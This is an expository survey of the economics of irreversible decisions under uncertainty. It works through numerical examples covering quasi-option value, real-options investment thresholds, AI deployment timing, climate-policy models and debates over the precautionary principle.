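The argument for a small trial also assumes that a small trial can do only a little harm. Suppose instead that the project releases an organism that, if it turns out to be harmful, will spread from the trial plot and cause the whole loss of 4. The 1 per cent trial is then worth 0.01 + 3 − 2 = 1.01, hardly more than waiting without learning, and she would do better to go ahead in full.

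### Fisher and Hanemann's reply

Fisher and Hanemann accepted Freeman's logic, writing that it "surely requires no algebra" to see that learning by doing strengthens the case for some development. But they disputed how often it applies. Oil companies off the California coast may need to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds enough oil to sell, but that uncertainty is about the benefits of development. In most cases where economists had applied quasi-option value, the uncertainty was about the environmental damage or the benefits of preservation. Research usually answers such questions, even if a plan to develop the land prompts it.

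They agreed that a planner should not pay more for information than it is worth. In the two-period example, she should go ahead without a study that costs more than 1.

They also examined Freeman's assumption that any amount of development reveals everything. Under that assumption, the planner should either develop all of the land or carry out the smallest possible trial. Fisher and Hanemann calculated quasi-option value for the land that this trial leaves untouched. With a 1 per cent trial, the example is worth 2.99 if she learns the answer from it and 1.01 if she learns nothing. The difference of 1.98 is almost the same as the 2 she would get from learning by waiting. In the published version of their reply, they called the finding that quasi-option value is positive "surprisingly robust".

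Attanasi and Montesano objected that the 1.01 belongs to a plan nobody would choose, since a planner who expected to learn nothing would develop all of the land and get 2. The positive figure is also now a reason to prefer a trial to full development, and no longer a reason to leave the land alone, so Freeman's practical point holds wherever his assumption about learning does.

Development can also destroy what people would have learned from. Graham-Tomasi points out that conservation will often increase learning, which strengthens the case for waiting. For example, a botanist can collect samples from a standing forest for decades, but not after loggers have cleared it.

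### What a case for waiting has to establish

The direction of the irreversibility effect depends on which choice is hard to undo. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) shows that if a government may be unable to reduce an investment later, it should start with less than it would if it could adjust freely, and if it may be unable to increase the investment, it should start with more. By this reasoning, a nature reserve that can lose land but never regain it should start large. If the government may be unable to adjust the investment in either direction, the best starting level could be higher or lower than under free adjustment.

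If today's choice only removes later options, as flooding the valley does, the 1974 conclusion also holds for partial development. If it also changes what later choices will yield, the analyst has to compare how much the news would be worth at different levels of commitment. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds if information is worth more in more flexible positions. In the factory example, learning the price adds 0.25 to expected profit for a firm with 1 machine and 0.31 for a firm with 1.56 machines, so the prospect of learning it is a reason to order more machines.

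An argument for waiting also needs a source of information that does not depend on going ahead. For the dam, the analyst must identify a survey that will be done before the valley is flooded, say when its results are due, and specify which result would stop construction. If the information can only come from going ahead, the analyst must estimate how large a trial would have to be and whether the harm would be confined to the trial.

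## Real options, 1983 to 1996: how large the value of waiting is

Environmental economists had worked out when the prospect of new information is a reason to wait. Economists who studied business investment asked how much a project must be worth before a firm should go ahead. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, they found that the project should be worth about twice what it costs.

### Only the bad news counts

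In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Ben Bernanke (1980) sought to explain why business investment sometimes collapses and then recovers within a few years. He assumed that a firm can't undo an investment and that it learns more about the returns over time. Delay has a cost, such as lost output. The firm should invest now only if that cost exceeds the probability that the next news will make it regret having invested, multiplied by what it would then pay to undo the investment if it could.

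In the two-period example, delay costs 1 and the expected regret is half of 4, or 2, so the planner should wait. The gain of 6 doesn't affect this decision, just as it doesn't affect quasi-option value. If the gain were 600, going ahead would be worth 299 and waiting 300, so she should still wait.

Economists call this the *bad news principle*, a name taken from the published version of Bernanke's paper (1983). It implies that a project can become more valuable yet less urgent. If the possible loss is 2 instead of 4, going ahead and waiting are both worth 3. If the gain then rises from 6 to 20 and the loss from 2 to 3, going ahead is worth 9.5, but waiting is worth 10.

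Bernanke used this reasoning to explain how one event could stop investment across an economy. In his example, oil exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Firms can buy machines that use a lot of energy, which are very productive if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which do better if it survives. Waiting can be better than buying either kind, even though every machine earns something and idle money earns nothing. Suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving each period and firms value returns next period at 90 per cent of the same returns now. Firms should then wait if, both with and without the cartel, the less suitable machine yields less than about 82 per cent of what the better one would. They start investing again once the cartel has lasted long enough to look permanent.

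Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, extended the principle to profits that rise and fall over many periods. Maoz concluded that if a government taxes or caps only profits above the level at which a firm would invest, the project becomes less valuable, but the firm should still invest at the same level of profit.

### A factory as an option

A *call option* on a share gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy the share at a fixed price. A firm that can build a factory now or later has a similar right, since it can pay the building cost and receive an asset whose value changes. In 1977 Stewart Myers coined the term *real option* for such rights over physical investments.

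Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. The firm can sell this year's widget for $100. Next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the firm builds now, its expected sales have a present value of $1,100, so the investment has a net present value of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has an even chance of paying $800 for a factory worth $1,650. That chance has a net present value of $386, so the firm should wait.

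The bad news principle explains the $86 difference, which can be calculated without the possible price of $150. By waiting, the firm loses $100 from this year's widget but saves about $73 in interest on the building cost. It saves another $114 on average because, if the price falls, it avoids paying $800 for a factory worth $550.

Building the factory uses up the option, so Pindyck counts the option's value as a cost of building. The full cost is $800 + $386 = $1,186, which exceeds the $1,100 the factory is worth. The firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, so the factory must be worth at least 1.7 times its cost.

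Pindyck also found the $386 value by a method from finance. Suppose an investor holds the option to build and has sold 8.5 borrowed widgets, which he must replace next year. If the price rises, the option is worth $850 and he owes $1,275. If it falls, the option is worth nothing and he owes $425. He owes a net $425 either way, so his position carries no risk and must earn the ordinary interest rate. He also pays $85 to borrow the widgets, and with that included, the position earns that rate only if the option is worth $386 today.

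This method requires a traded asset whose price moves with the value of the project. Copper and oil producers can usually find one. Without one, the analyst can still compare the expected values of investing and waiting, but has to choose a discount rate without guidance from the market. A government deciding whether to dam a wild valley will usually be in this position, because the valley's undiscovered plants have no market price.

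### A project worth twice its cost

In Pindyck's factory example, all the uncertainty ends after one year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, instead let a project's value change continually, so the firm always knows the project's current value but not its future value. They published the paper in 1986, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* brought the approach to a wide audience in 1994.

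One of McDonald and Siegel's examples is a government that is considering a canal through Everglades National Park, which would damage the ecology beyond repair. Let V be the present value of the benefits if the government or firm goes ahead today. In the model, V changes over a short time dt by

dV = αV dt + σV dz.

Here α is the average growth rate of V, and dz is a random shock with an average of zero and a variance of dt. The *volatility* σ is the standard deviation of yearly percentage changes in V. At a volatility of 20 per cent, a 20 per cent change in one year would be unremarkable. The project costs I, which the firm cannot recover.

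The rule also depends on the interest rate r and the *payout rate* δ, the yearly return the firm gives up by not owning the finished project. This return is like the dividend the holder of a call option misses by not yet owning the share. The payout rate δ equals the return investors require on an asset with the same risk, minus α.

The firm should invest once V reaches the threshold

V* = β/(β − 1) × I,

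where

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √{ [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² }.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose that the firm plans to invest as soon as V reaches some target C. A dollar that the firm will receive on reaching the target is worth (V/C)^β today. A higher target makes this smaller, because V will take longer to reach it and may never do so. The whole plan is worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β.

If a project has a cost of 1 and a present value of 1, and β is 2, a target of 1.5 makes the plan worth 0.5 × (1/1.5)² = 0.22. A target of 2 makes it worth 1 × (1/2)² = 0.25, and a target of 3 makes it worth 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22. The best target is 2, which is also what the formula gives.

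β equals 2 when the interest rate and the payout rate are both 4 per cent and volatility is 20 per cent. The following table gives the multiple of its cost that a project must be worth at this and other volatilities, with an interest rate of 4 per cent throughout.

| Volatility | Payout rate 4 per cent | Payout rate 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 20 per cent | 2.0 | 1.4 |
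| 40 per cent | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Pindyck considers a volatility of 20 or 30 per cent conservative for many projects. A firm that follows the usual rule and invests as soon as a project is worth more than it costs may therefore be investing much too early. The project value at which a firm should invest rises with volatility even if the firm is risk-neutral.

A firm that invests slightly below the threshold loses less than the multiple suggests. With the 4 per cent rates and 20 per cent volatility, a project that costs 1 and is worth 1.5 yields 0.5 if the firm invests now, while the option to wait is worth 0.56, so the firm loses only 0.06 by investing early. If it invests when the project is worth just 1, it gains nothing and gives up an option worth 0.25.

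A higher interest rate can raise or lower the threshold, depending on what else the analyst holds fixed. McDonald and Siegel hold the growth rate of V fixed, so a higher interest rate also raises the return forgone by waiting. With no average growth and a variance of 0.02, raising the rate from 2 to 5 per cent lowers their multiple from 2.0 to 1.56. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed. A higher interest rate then reduces the present value of a future payment of I without reducing the value of the project's benefits, so the threshold rises.

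The formula gives exact numbers, but they are only as reliable as the volatility estimate used to calculate them. A mining company can estimate the volatility of copper prices from market records. A planner with no comparable record for the valley can conclude from the formula that she should require more than a bare surplus of benefits over costs, but she can't tell whether the benefits should be 1.4 or 3.7 times the costs.

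### Getting out, and getting in later

In both the factory and canal cases, the investment is strictly irreversible and the option to invest never expires. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) relaxed both assumptions. A firm that invests today gives up an option to invest later, but if it can resell its equipment, even at a loss, it also gains an option to withdraw. This resembles a *put option*, the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Abel and colleagues found that, in general, the option to expand later reduces the incentive to invest now, and the option to withdraw raises it.

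Suppose that, in the two-period example, the planner can undo the project in the second period at a reversal cost of c and so avoid the loss of 4. If c is less than 4, she will pay it whenever the bad news arrives. Going ahead is then worth

1 + ½ × 6 − ½ × c = 4 − c/2.

Waiting is still worth 3, because a planner who waits never starts the bad project. She should therefore go ahead if reversal costs less than 2 and wait if it costs more. If reversal costs 1, for example, going ahead is worth 3.5. The option to withdraw adds 1.5 to the original value of 2, which more than makes up for losing the chance to wait.

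An AI developer keeps this kind of option by releasing a hosted model and gives it up by publishing the weights. The calculation also assumes that withdrawal avoids the whole loss, so the developer's reversal cost is only part of what matters. If half of the harm happens before the planner can act, going ahead at a reversal cost of 1 is worth 1 + 3 − ½ × (2 + 1) = 2.5, and she should wait.

In the two-period example, once the reversal cost is below 4, each further reduction of 1 adds the same amount to the value of going ahead. Andrew Abel and Janice Eberly's *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996) reaches a different conclusion for a firm that can keep buying and selling equipment as conditions change. The firm should buy when the return on an extra machine rises above an upper limit, sell when it falls below a lower one, and otherwise do nothing. The two limits would be the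 same if the firm could resell machines for what it paid, but even a small gap between the purchase and resale prices puts them closer to the limits for fully irreversible investment than to those for free reversal.

One reason is that a firm with no resale loss would constantly buy and sell, so even a small loss each time it resold would become expensive. Such a firm gets most of the benefit of reversibility only when reversal is almost free. Someone who argues that a decision is "mostly reversible" therefore still has to say how much reversing it would cost and how often the decision-maker would have to reverse it.

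The value of waiting also depends on whether the planner can act later. If she must go ahead now or never, waiting is worth nothing and the old rule is correct. Pindyck gives the examples of a patent about to expire and a market with room for only one firm, which a competitor is about to enter. Even a risk of losing the opportunity can justify going ahead now. In the two-period example, waiting is worth 3 if the planner can certainly start later, but only 2 if there is a one-in-three chance that she can't. If that chance is any higher, she should go ahead at once.

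McDonald and Siegel included the same risk in their model by allowing a project's value to drop suddenly to zero, as it might if a rival brought out a better product first. This has the same effect on the threshold as adding the yearly probability of the drop to the firm's discount rate. With no average growth, an interest rate of 4 per cent and volatility of 20 per cent, a 10 per cent yearly risk lowers the multiple from 2.0 to about 1.5.

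A gradual loss of value also makes waiting less attractive, but some reason to wait may remain. McDonald and Siegel found that, with an interest rate of 2 per cent and a variance of 0.02, a firm should wait until a project is worth 1.2 times its cost even if the project's value is falling by an average of 5 per cent a year.

### Two option values

Dixit and Pindyck's option value differs from Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, although economists sometimes treat them as the same. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) explains the difference. Quasi-option value is the value of new information to a planner who is going to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what she gains from being able to postpone the decision until that information arrives, rather than having to act now or never.

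In the two-period example, quasi-option value is 2. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 1, which is the value of the better choice between going ahead and waiting for news (3) minus the value of the better choice between going ahead and never starting (2).

Anthony Fisher argued that the two were equivalent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, hoped that this would allow environmental economists to borrow the much larger body of results on financial options. He took the planner's best result with news and subtracted her best result without it:

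max{2, 3} − max{2, 1} = 3 − 2 = 1.

The value of going ahead, 2, appears in both brackets, and Fisher cancelled it. That leaves 3 − 1 = 2, the quasi-option value. But cancelling is valid only if the planner would wait in both cases, and here she would go ahead if she expected no news. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Mensink and Requate in 2005 traced the error to a faulty inequality, and Fisher conceded the point that year.

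Traeger connects the two values through a third, which he calls the *simple option value*. This is the value of being able to start the project later without learning anything more, and in the example it is 1. A planner should go ahead now if the project's ordinary net present value exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Here the net present value is 2 and the other two total 3, so she should wait. The difference of 1 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

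The following table changes only the first-period return in the two-period example.

| First-period return | Net present value of going ahead | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck option value | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Wait |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | Go ahead |

Quasi-option value stays at 2 because the news would help a waiting planner equally in all three cases. Dixit and Pindyck's option value also depends on what she gains or loses by delaying. In the first row, their option value exceeds quasi-option value because she avoids a first-period loss by waiting. In the last row, she would lose more by delaying than she would gain from the news, so she would not wait.

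Pindyck's factory example shows the same difference. Its quasi-option value is $114, the average saving from not building when the price falls. Waiting a year costs the firm $100 in sales but saves it $73 in interest, for a net cost of about $27. Subtracting this from the $114 leaves $86, which is Dixit and Pindyck's option value.

Traeger considers Dixit and Pindyck's version the simpler guide to a decision, since the planner should wait whenever it is positive and can use the ordinary rule when it is zero. The 2015 paper goes further and finds quasi-option value of only limited use in applied work. But quasi-option value is still needed to work out how much of the case for waiting comes from learning. In the first row of the table, a planner would want to wait even if the biologists cancelled their survey, but she could not tell this from the Dixit–Pindyck figure of 3. An analyst who reports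 an "option value" should therefore say which of the two it is, and should never add them together, because they partly count the same benefit.

### What mining and oil companies did

*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined whether investment in new capacity at Canadian copper mines followed the theory's recommendations. The study calculated the value of the option to invest both with the pricing method from finance and by comparing expected values. It let the size of each project depend on economic conditions, since a company that waits may build a larger or smaller mine. The investment records were incompatible with the rule of investing whenever net present value is positive, but the option model explained both the size and the timing of the investments well.

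Copper mining suits the theory unusually well. A mine has few other uses, and the company can follow the price of copper without opening a mine. The test is therefore good evidence about learning by waiting, but not about investments that a firm must make to learn. A good fit also doesn't show that managers calculate β, because a company that simply demanded a large margin over cost whenever prices were volatile could produce similar records.

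Pindyck illustrates the theory with the behavior of oil companies in the mid-1980s. When oil prices fell and uncertainty about future prices rose, the companies spent less on developing oil fields and produced less, yet paid more than ever for offshore leases and other land containing oil. The theory can explain both changes, because greater uncertainty makes the right to drill more valuable and also makes it better to put off drilling. Pindyck does not test other explanations.

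### Pilot early, commit late

A firm that wants to use AI in its own operations faces a similar choice. To connect a model to its data and procedures, the firm must spend money it cannot recover, and a better model may appear soon afterwards. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) added a third alternative, the *pilot*, to the usual choice between acting and waiting. A pilot is a limited trial that earns no operating income but teaches the firm's staff how to prepare data, check the model's output and redesign their work.

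The model has two periods. A firm that deploys now pays the full cost, earns income immediately, and captures only part of any later improvement in AI, depending on how easily it can replace components of its system. A firm that waits sees how far AI has improved and deploys only if that would be profitable. A firm that runs a pilot does the same, but what it has learned lets it earn more from any given level of AI.

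Tewari compared the three courses with illustrative figures. Full deployment costs 2, while a pilot costs 0.12 and raises the firm's ability to use AI by half. Today's AI has a level of 1. In the table, the *upgrade share* is the part of later improvement that an early deployment captures.

| Expected level of AI in the second period | Upgrade share | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
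| 1.8 | 20 per cent | −0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 80 per cent | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 20 per cent | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 90 per cent | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

When the upgrade share is only 20 per cent, faster progress strengthens the case for a pilot far more than the case for full deployment. Raising the expected level of AI from 1.8 to 2.4 adds 0.61 to the value of a pilot but only 0.11 to the value of deploying. Tewari calls this the "AI waiting paradox", because better technology can make a firm keener to use AI but less willing to commit to today's version. With a more flexible system, deploying now can be the best choice, but the firm must be able to capture about half of the later improvement at an expected level of 1.8, and nearly three quarters at 2.4.

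If uncertainty about progress increases but the average stays the same, waiting and running a pilot both become more valuable, because the firm can decline to deploy if progress is disappointing. The value of deploying now does not change, because it depends only on the average. Tewari's extension to continuous time leaves out the pilot and produces the same kind of threshold as McDonald and Siegel's model. Uncertainty raises this threshold, and a flexible system lowers it.

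Freeman's planner needs a trial to get new information, but Tewari's firm would learn how far AI has improved even if it did nothing. The firm's pilot adds skill, by an amount the model treats as known in advance. A pilot is worth running only if the extra profit it makes possible later exceeds its cost, so an impressive demonstration has little value if the firm learns nothing from it that it can use with the next AI model.

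The figures are not estimates from real firms. The model also ignores the cost of building a flexible system and treats competition only as a fixed penalty for delay. Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI and discloses that the paper's themes could affect the firm's investments. More importantly for decisions about release, the model counts only the modelled firm's own profits. The irreversible loss is the money spent on installation, and the model leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm.

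## Climate policy and the precautionary principle, 1990 to 2006

In most of the cases so far, a planner who waits gives up some income but leaves the world as it was. Climate policy is different because carbon dioxide emitted while waiting for better evidence will still be in the atmosphere when the evidence arrives. Money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover if the evidence is reassuring. During the 1990s, economists tried to work out which of these losses should weigh more, while governments were writing a precautionary principle into treaties and national laws.

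### When waiting does lasting damage

In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) had already studied a case in which the irreversible mistake is a failure to act, which they called a "sin of omission". Their example was a polluted lake. Sewage feeds algae, which sink to the bottom and release their nutrients again, so the lake stays green for years after the sewage stops. Trout recover even more slowly, and may never return if another fish has taken their place. A regulator who controls the sewage now can let the pollution resume if the lake turns out never to have been in danger, but a regulator who waits cannot restore the lake if it turns out to have passed the point of recovery.

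A regulator that builds a treatment plant cannot recover the construction cost. Whether it should build early depends on how that cost compares with the damage from waiting.

Suppose that going ahead in the two-period example means starting an early programme of emission cuts. It yields 1 now, and then +6 if climate damage proves severe or −4 if it proves mild. Waiting for the news was worth 3 and going ahead was worth 2. Suppose also that the gases emitted during the wait cause a further, irreversible loss. If this loss is more than 1 on average, waiting is worth less than 2, and the planner should go ahead. A loss of 2.5 that occurs only in the severe case would be enough, since it averages 1.25. If the planner could repair the damage later for less than 1 on average, she should still wait.

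Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, called unrecoverable spending a *sunk cost* of acting early and avoided permanent damage a *sunk benefit*. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, and is too favourable to early action in the first case and too unfavourable in the second. These definitions alone do not establish which error is larger.

### How much to cut while still learning

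Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, modelled how learning affects policy when both environmental damage and spending on pollution control may be irreversible. A government that expects to know more later may want to emit less today in case the damage is severe and permanent, but it may also want to buy less pollution-control equipment in case it turns out not to need it. In an earlier version of the model, which Pindyck summarises, the pollutant never disappears, and the government learns more about the damage before deciding a second time. If none of the cost of cutting emissions is sunk, faster learning is a reason to emit less at first. If some of it is sunk, faster learning can be a reason to emit either less or more at first.

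Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, left out sunk investment in equipment and still found that the case for emitting less did not always hold. The simplest model of global warming met neither of Epstein's conditions, so they could not use his theorem to tell whether better information should raise or lower emissions. They derived a separate condition under which the irreversibility effect holds. In a working-paper version, they also added learning to an existing empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, a government that expected better information about the damage should cut emissions less now than one that expected none.

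A small example shows how this can happen. In each of two periods, an economy gains e − ½e² from emitting an amount e, so without a climate policy it would emit 1 per period. In the second period, the gases cause damage of ½θ times the square of total emissions over both periods. At first, the planner knows only that θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If she will learn nothing more, she should cut emissions by 50 per cent in both periods.

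If she will learn θ before the second period, she should cut by only 40 per cent in the first. In the second, she can then cut by 80 per cent if θ is 1 and not at all if it is 0. A tonne emitted today does less harm on average, because she will offset part of it later if θ is 1, the only case in which it does harm.

The table adds a second set of odds, in which θ is 5 with probability one in ten and 0 otherwise. The average is still ½, but the bad case is rarer and much worse. Each figure is the share of emissions the planner should cut in the first period.

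| What she expects | θ is 0 or 1 | θ is 0 or, rarely, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No news | 50% | 50% |
| News, and she can adjust everything later | 40% | 15% |
| News, but she cannot take gas out of the air | 40% | 33% |
| News, but she cannot reduce cuts already made | 29% | 8% |
| News, and she can do neither | 29% | 21% |

In the right-hand column, being unable to remove the gas raises the best first-period cut from 15 to 33 per cent. This irreversibility effect favours caution, but the planner still cuts less than she would if she expected no news. The effect is absent in the middle column because she would not want emissions below zero even after bad news. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) thought it rather unlikely that a real government would ever want negative emissions. They were more concerned that heavy emissions today would force severe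 cuts later.

Sunk equipment lowers the best first-period emissions cut in both columns. Because the equipment is sunk, the planner is worse off whenever the news is good, which happens half the time in the middle column and nine times in ten in the right-hand column.

The example also fails both of Epstein's conditions. As the planner's estimate of θ rises, the expected harm from a tonne emitted earlier at first rises more and more slowly, because she plans larger cuts to offset it. Once she plans to cut all emissions, she can offset no more of it, and the harm rises in full proportion to θ.

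### When to start

Pindyck asked when a regulator should adopt a policy that it can adopt at any time. In his main example, a pollutant builds up from emissions of 300,000 tons a year, and 2 per cent of the accumulated amount disappears each year. Ending the emissions permanently costs $2 billion, all of it sunk. Each accumulated ton now causes $20 of damage a year, but this figure changes randomly, with no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent. The discount rate is 4 per cent.

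Ending the emissions today would avoid damage with a present value of $2.5 billion, so the policy passes the ordinary test by $0.5 billion. But the option to adopt it at the best later date is worth $0.78 billion. Under the ordinary rule, the regulator would act once the yearly damage per ton reached $16. In Pindyck's model, the regulator waits until the damage reaches $32, or about $60 if volatility is 40 per cent. The canal and factory investors in the previous section faced the same kind of threshold for the same reason.

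In Pindyck's model, permanent damage makes the regulator act earlier. If the pollutant never disappeared, the ordinary threshold would fall from $16 to about $10.70, and the threshold with uncertainty from $32 to about $21.30. But uncertainty still doubles the threshold, and greater uncertainty is always a reason for more delay, however long the pollutant lasts.

He explained this result by noting that adopting the policy commits the regulator to a different path for all future emissions, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. The result held when he let the regulator cut emissions gradually. In one simulation without uncertainty, the regulator immediately cut emissions from 300,000 to about 70,000 tons a year. With more uncertainty, it allowed higher emissions at the start.

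The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions that all the money is sunk, which Pindyck conceded may be extreme, and that damage grows smoothly. Under the second assumption, a year's delay can never push the environment past a point of no return, whereas it could in Fisher and Hanemann's lake example.

Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, modelled a possible catastrophe whose probability could rise with the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. They cited an estimate that 13 to 18 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide stays there for several thousand years. In their model, the lasting build-up of gas influenced the best level of emissions more than sunk investment in equipment did. They noted that this was somewhat at odds with earlier findings. But nobody in the model can use new information, because the catastrophe permanently ends all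 benefits and leaves nothing to adjust. The finding therefore concerns foresight, like the early study of Hells Canyon, and not the value of waiting for information. In a two-period numerical model with learning, sunk investment had the stronger influence.

This work produced no general answer. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because irreversible environmental damage and the sunk costs of reducing pollution have opposing effects. An analyst has to estimate both for the policy in question. Sunk costs are small for a temporary emissions limit that requires no new equipment, but large for replacing a country's power stations.

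### Principle 15

In 1992, governments at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro adopted a declaration on the environment. Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

Claude Henry, who proved the irreversibility effect in 1974, and Marc Henry describe this wording as a compromise in *Formalization and applications of the Precautionary Principle* (2002). A 1984 conference on the North Sea had concluded that coastal states must not wait for proof of harm before acting, and by 1990 later North Sea conferences were using the term "Precautionary Principle". The United States held that expensive measures were unacceptable without clear evidence that people were causing the greenhouse effect. The Rio text therefore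 refers only to a precautionary "approach" and requires the measures to be cost-effective.

Like the 1974 theory, Principle 15 is concerned with timing and irreversible damage. A government that applies the old rule to a dam of doubtful value will build too readily. If it follows Principle 15, it will at least not cite missing evidence as a reason to build now. Leaving the valley alone for a few years is also cheap, and the government can end the delay at any time.

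Quasi-option value supports the precautionary principle poorly when prevention is itself expensive and hard to reverse. In the theory, uncertainty that research will soon reduce is a reason to postpone whichever act is harder to undo. If that act is scrapping coal-fired power stations, the theory may recommend waiting, but Principle 15 rules out the most natural argument for waiting, which is that the science is still uncertain. Gollier (2001) objected in *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?* that the principle contradicts the sensible rule of looking before you leap. Principle 15's requirement that measures be cost-effective reduces this conflict only if the analyst counts the lost option to wait as a cost.

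Principle 15 also covers damage that is serious but reversible, where the option argument gives little support for precaution. It applies whether or not anyone expects to learn more, although there is no quasi-option value without learning. France's Barnier law of 1995 is closer to the theory on the first point, because it requires the damage to be both serious and irreversible.

Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, proposed a reading that fits the theory better. *Prevention* manages a risk whose probabilities are stable, while *precaution* is a careful, temporary decision that deals with a current lack of knowledge. Treich used the ozone layer as an example of a failure to take precaution. By 1974, scientists knew that chlorine high in the atmosphere could destroy ozone, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol to limit the responsible chemicals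 until 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Treich granted that in 1974 a catastrophe looked improbable and that the cost of cutting emissions would surely have far exceeded the expected benefits. But that comparison ignored irreversibility and the chance of learning more. Treich did not calculate what a full analysis in 1974 would have recommended.

### Prudence and risk aversion

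Gollier and colleagues asked when the prospect of scientific progress is a reason to take more preventive action now. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. They consume c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and a share δ of the first amount is still harmful in the second. The damage per unit, x, is unknown at first, but scientists may learn about it before people choose c₂. Society chooses c₁ to maximize

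u(c₁) + E[ max E( v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | news ) ],

where u and v measure satisfaction in the two periods, and the maximum is over c₂.

Better information has two opposite effects on c₁. It lets society choose c₂ more wisely, which makes the future look richer and gives people less reason to hold back today. But it also makes future consumption harder to predict, because c₂ will respond strongly to the news, and this gives people a reason to be careful today.

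The strength of the first effect depends on *absolute risk aversion*, A = −v″/v′, which measures how much a person would pay to avoid a small gamble. The strength of the second depends on *absolute prudence*, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how much more she saves when her future becomes riskier. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information reduces c₁ only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion:

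P ≥ 2A.

This condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if x can take only two values, or if v belongs to a common family of functions that includes those with constant relative risk aversion. For any function outside that family, some risks make society consume more when it expects better information and others make it consume less.

Suppose someone with 100 to spend faces an even chance of gaining or losing 10, and her relative risk aversion is 2. She would pay 1 to avoid the gamble. If she can't avoid it, she will save as much as if she were certain to lose 1.5. Her prudence is therefore one and a half times her risk aversion, which is too little to meet the condition. If her relative risk aversion were ½, she would pay about 0.25 to avoid the gamble and otherwise save as if she were certain to lose about 0.75, so she would meet the condition.

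If relative risk aversion is a constant γ, then A = γ/c and P = (γ + 1)/c at any level of consumption c. The condition becomes γ + 1 ≥ 2γ, which holds only if γ is at most 1. This is the same threshold as in the savings example of the 1980s. When γ = 1, v is a logarithm and the two effects cancel.

Gollier and colleagues reported that statistical estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Most of that range lies above 1, where expected scientific progress is by itself a reason to consume more of the suspect good now and take stronger measures later if necessary. An argument for early prevention based on society's dislike of risk may therefore backfire, because a strong dislike of risk usually comes with a high γ.

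This result does not cancel the irreversibility effect. Gollier and colleagues studied that effect by requiring that c₂ not be negative, which means people cannot remove the toxic product from the environment. In their simulations with γ at ½, the best c₁ fell from 10 to 4 as the expected news became more reliable, and to below 2 when they added irreversibility. With γ at 1, news had no effect until it was reliable enough for irreversibility to matter, and then it lowered c₁. With γ at 2, the two effects opposed each other, so better news could raise or lower c₁. They suggested that learning had appeared unimportant in several well-known climate models because those models used logarithmic utility and left out irreversibility.

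A private firm may have little reason to wait even when society should. Suppose the firm in the two-period example receives all the gains from going ahead but bears only a share s of the loss of 4. Going ahead is then worth 4 − 2s to the firm, and waiting is still worth 3, so it will go ahead if it bears less than half of the loss. Countries have the same problem with emissions, since each pays for its own cuts but receives only part of the benefit. Precaution is therefore unlikely to emerge from competition or from countries acting separately, so someone has to require it.

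Gollier and Treich (2020) warn in *Precautionary principle* that interested parties may exploit missing evidence, and that governments can use the precautionary principle for demagogy or to protect domestic industries from trade.

### Precaution on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguished several versions of the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), published in the magazine *Regulation*. He wrote that no reasonable person could object to the weakest, but that the strongest would require a fundamental change in how governments regulate. A strong version requires people to avoid any step that creates a risk of harm until clear evidence shows that it is safe. Sunstein (2003) gave the catchphrase as "better safe than sorry".

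Sunstein objects that regulation also creates risks, so a government that consistently applied the strong version of the precautionary principle could neither act nor refrain from acting. A ban on nuclear power, for example, may lead to more coal smoke, and its supporters cannot prove that the ban is safe. People who find the principle helpful usually consider the risks on only one side. The climate models show the same difficulty quantitatively. A planner may regret both the emissions and the investment in equipment to reduce them, so the planner cannot find the right policy by resolving to avoid irreversible losses.

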